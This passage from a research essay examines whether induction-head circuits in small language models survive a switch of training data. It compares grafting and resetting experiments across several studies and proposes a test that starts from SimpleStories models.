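The hand-built circuit used the heads' positions and some statistics from the English donor, but none of its weights. After 30 million words of English, the median perplexity was 88.4 for the baseline, 70.9 for the full donor and 70.5 for the hand-built circuit. The circuit therefore recovered 102 per cent of the full donor's benefit, a difference within the variation between seeds. It contains no knowledge of any language, so its function is enough to explain the head start. It may have done better than the graft because it was designed to work among random weights, while the grafted heads had developed alongside the rest of the donor.

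This account of the constant may not apply to the original TinyStories models, which encode positions in a learned table. The SimpleStories models use the Llama design, so they would be better places to look for the same circuit.

### What one 127M model leaves open

All of these interventions used one model design, one donor and one length of second stage, with three seeds. The only measure was perplexity. A larger model, or one trained for longer, could implement induction differently. The graft is also less selective than "six heads" suggests, because it includes the entire first layer and makes up 9.5 per cent of the weights between the embedding and the unembedding.

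The circuit's benefit didn't last either. After 300 million words, the English donor was only 0.8 per cent ahead of the baseline, which is within the noise. The best Shuffle-Dyck donor was 3 per cent ahead, although it had started with no induction heads. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism behind this smaller but longer-lasting advantage.

The part-of-speech donor is the most relevant to story models. Its training text kept the grammatical patterns of English but none of the words. That simplifies English far more drastically than a children's story does, and the donor's induction heads still survived. However, Fittschen and colleagues didn't graft or reset that donor's circuit, so the causal evidence comes only from a donor trained on ordinary English.

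A poorly trained donor can also hurt performance. Donors trained on a million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity by 24 to 51 per cent after 10 or 30 million words of second-stage training. The English SimpleStories collection is several hundred times larger than those training sets, so a fully trained story model may not have this problem, but an early checkpoint might.

### From FineWeb to OpenWebText

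Xu's 124M model kept the same five induction heads when training switched to OpenWebText without a reset. Four are in the ninth layer and one is in the eighth. Their attention to the induction target stayed roughly constant through all 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, and the share of heads that were attention sinks didn't change.

It matters more that these were the same heads than that there were still five. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reset every strong induction head during training and left the data unchanged. The model formed new ones and ended up with more than it would have had otherwise. A model could therefore lose its original induction heads after the switch to natural text and still have many later.

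Even so, this is a weak test of survival. Both collections are English web pages, so the heads remained just as useful after the switch, and changing them would have done little to lower the loss. The second stage was also short, and the model was already well trained. Xu compared where the heads attended but did not use ablation to test whether they still served the same function. Moving from children's stories to web pages, by contrast, would change the vocabulary, text length and kinds of repetition all at once.

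### Does attention carry over better than MLPs?

The automata study and the induction circuit both suggest that attention mechanisms carry over more readily than what MLPs store. The main evidence against this comes from *Procedural Pretraining*, in which Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on simple procedures, such as sorting or deduplicating a sequence, and then transferred only the attention weights, only the MLP weights, or both.

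| Second stage | Best weights to transfer |
|---|---|
| Natural language (WikiText and C4) | MLP only |
| Code without documentation | Attention only |
| Documented code, and mathematics problems in words | Both |

On C4, models that kept both the attention and MLP weights needed 55 per cent as much text as the baseline to reach the same loss, while models that kept only the MLP weights needed 42 per cent. So on natural language, the attention weights were the ones that reduced the saving, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found.

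Jiang and colleagues got a result closer to the automata study in a retrieval task, where a two-layer model had to find the value that belonged to a given key in a list. The model scored 11 per cent without earlier training and 19 per cent when it started with all the weights from a model trained to remove duplicates. Starting with only the attention weights from that model raised the score to 89 per cent.

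The two studies differ in synthetic data, model size and method. Lee and colleagues reset some parts and kept the rest, while Jiang and colleagues kept one kind of layer and reset the other. These methods can give conflicting results even on a single model. In the 127M model, resetting the first layer removes 70 per cent of the benefit, but keeping only that layer provides just 14 per cent, so a researcher using one method could call the layer essential or nearly useless depending on which they chose.

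Resetting the embeddings also biases all these experiments against MLPs. Suppose an MLP neuron responds to words about hunger. After the reset, the direction it reads is no longer related to hunger, so what the neuron stored is useless until the model relearns it. An induction head only has to check whether two tokens are the same, which it can do with any reasonably distinct embeddings. The experiments therefore can't show how well stored knowledge would survive in a model that kept its vocabulary.

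A better-supported hypothesis is that computations survive a reset when they don't depend on particular words, whichever kind of layer performs them. The constant from the first MLP is an example. If so, induction in a story model would be more likely to survive than the model's neurons for pirates and treasure, but this is no reason to dismiss MLPs in general.

### The missing test with stories

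Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, came close to testing transfer from a story model. They trained an 8M-parameter TinyStories model on either bracket languages or TinyStories, then switched to the other source. In the most flexible version, they retrained only the embeddings, layer normalisation and last layer.

| Change of text | Loss after the switch | Loss when trained on the new text from scratch |
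|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets to stories | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Stories to nested brackets | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Crossing brackets to stories | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Stories to crossing brackets | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The frozen layers of the story model worked well enough for brackets, but those of the bracket model didn't work well enough for stories. Training on stories may produce a wider range of computations. However, the models got about four times as many tokens to adjust to brackets as to stories, and the retrained last layer may account for much of the result. Freezing layers with random weights instead would show how much the story training contributed. The experiment also didn't test transfer to natural text.

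*Beyond Repetition* (2025) trained a 124M-parameter model on paragraphs that a language model had simplified, then on the human-written originals. This order improved the model's average score on six language tasks, but task scores can't show whether any particular mechanism survived the change in text.

A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could train a small Llama model on SimpleStories until it has induction heads, using a tokenizer that also suits natural text so that they can keep the embeddings. They would then continue training on part of the Pile from four versions of the model: one intact, one with its induction heads reset, one with the same number of random heads reset, and one with its MLPs reset. A baseline would start from well-chosen random weights, and every version would need several seeds. The circuit has survived if the original heads still perform induction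 and ablating them still damages it, but training on natural text has replaced the circuit if other heads have taken over.
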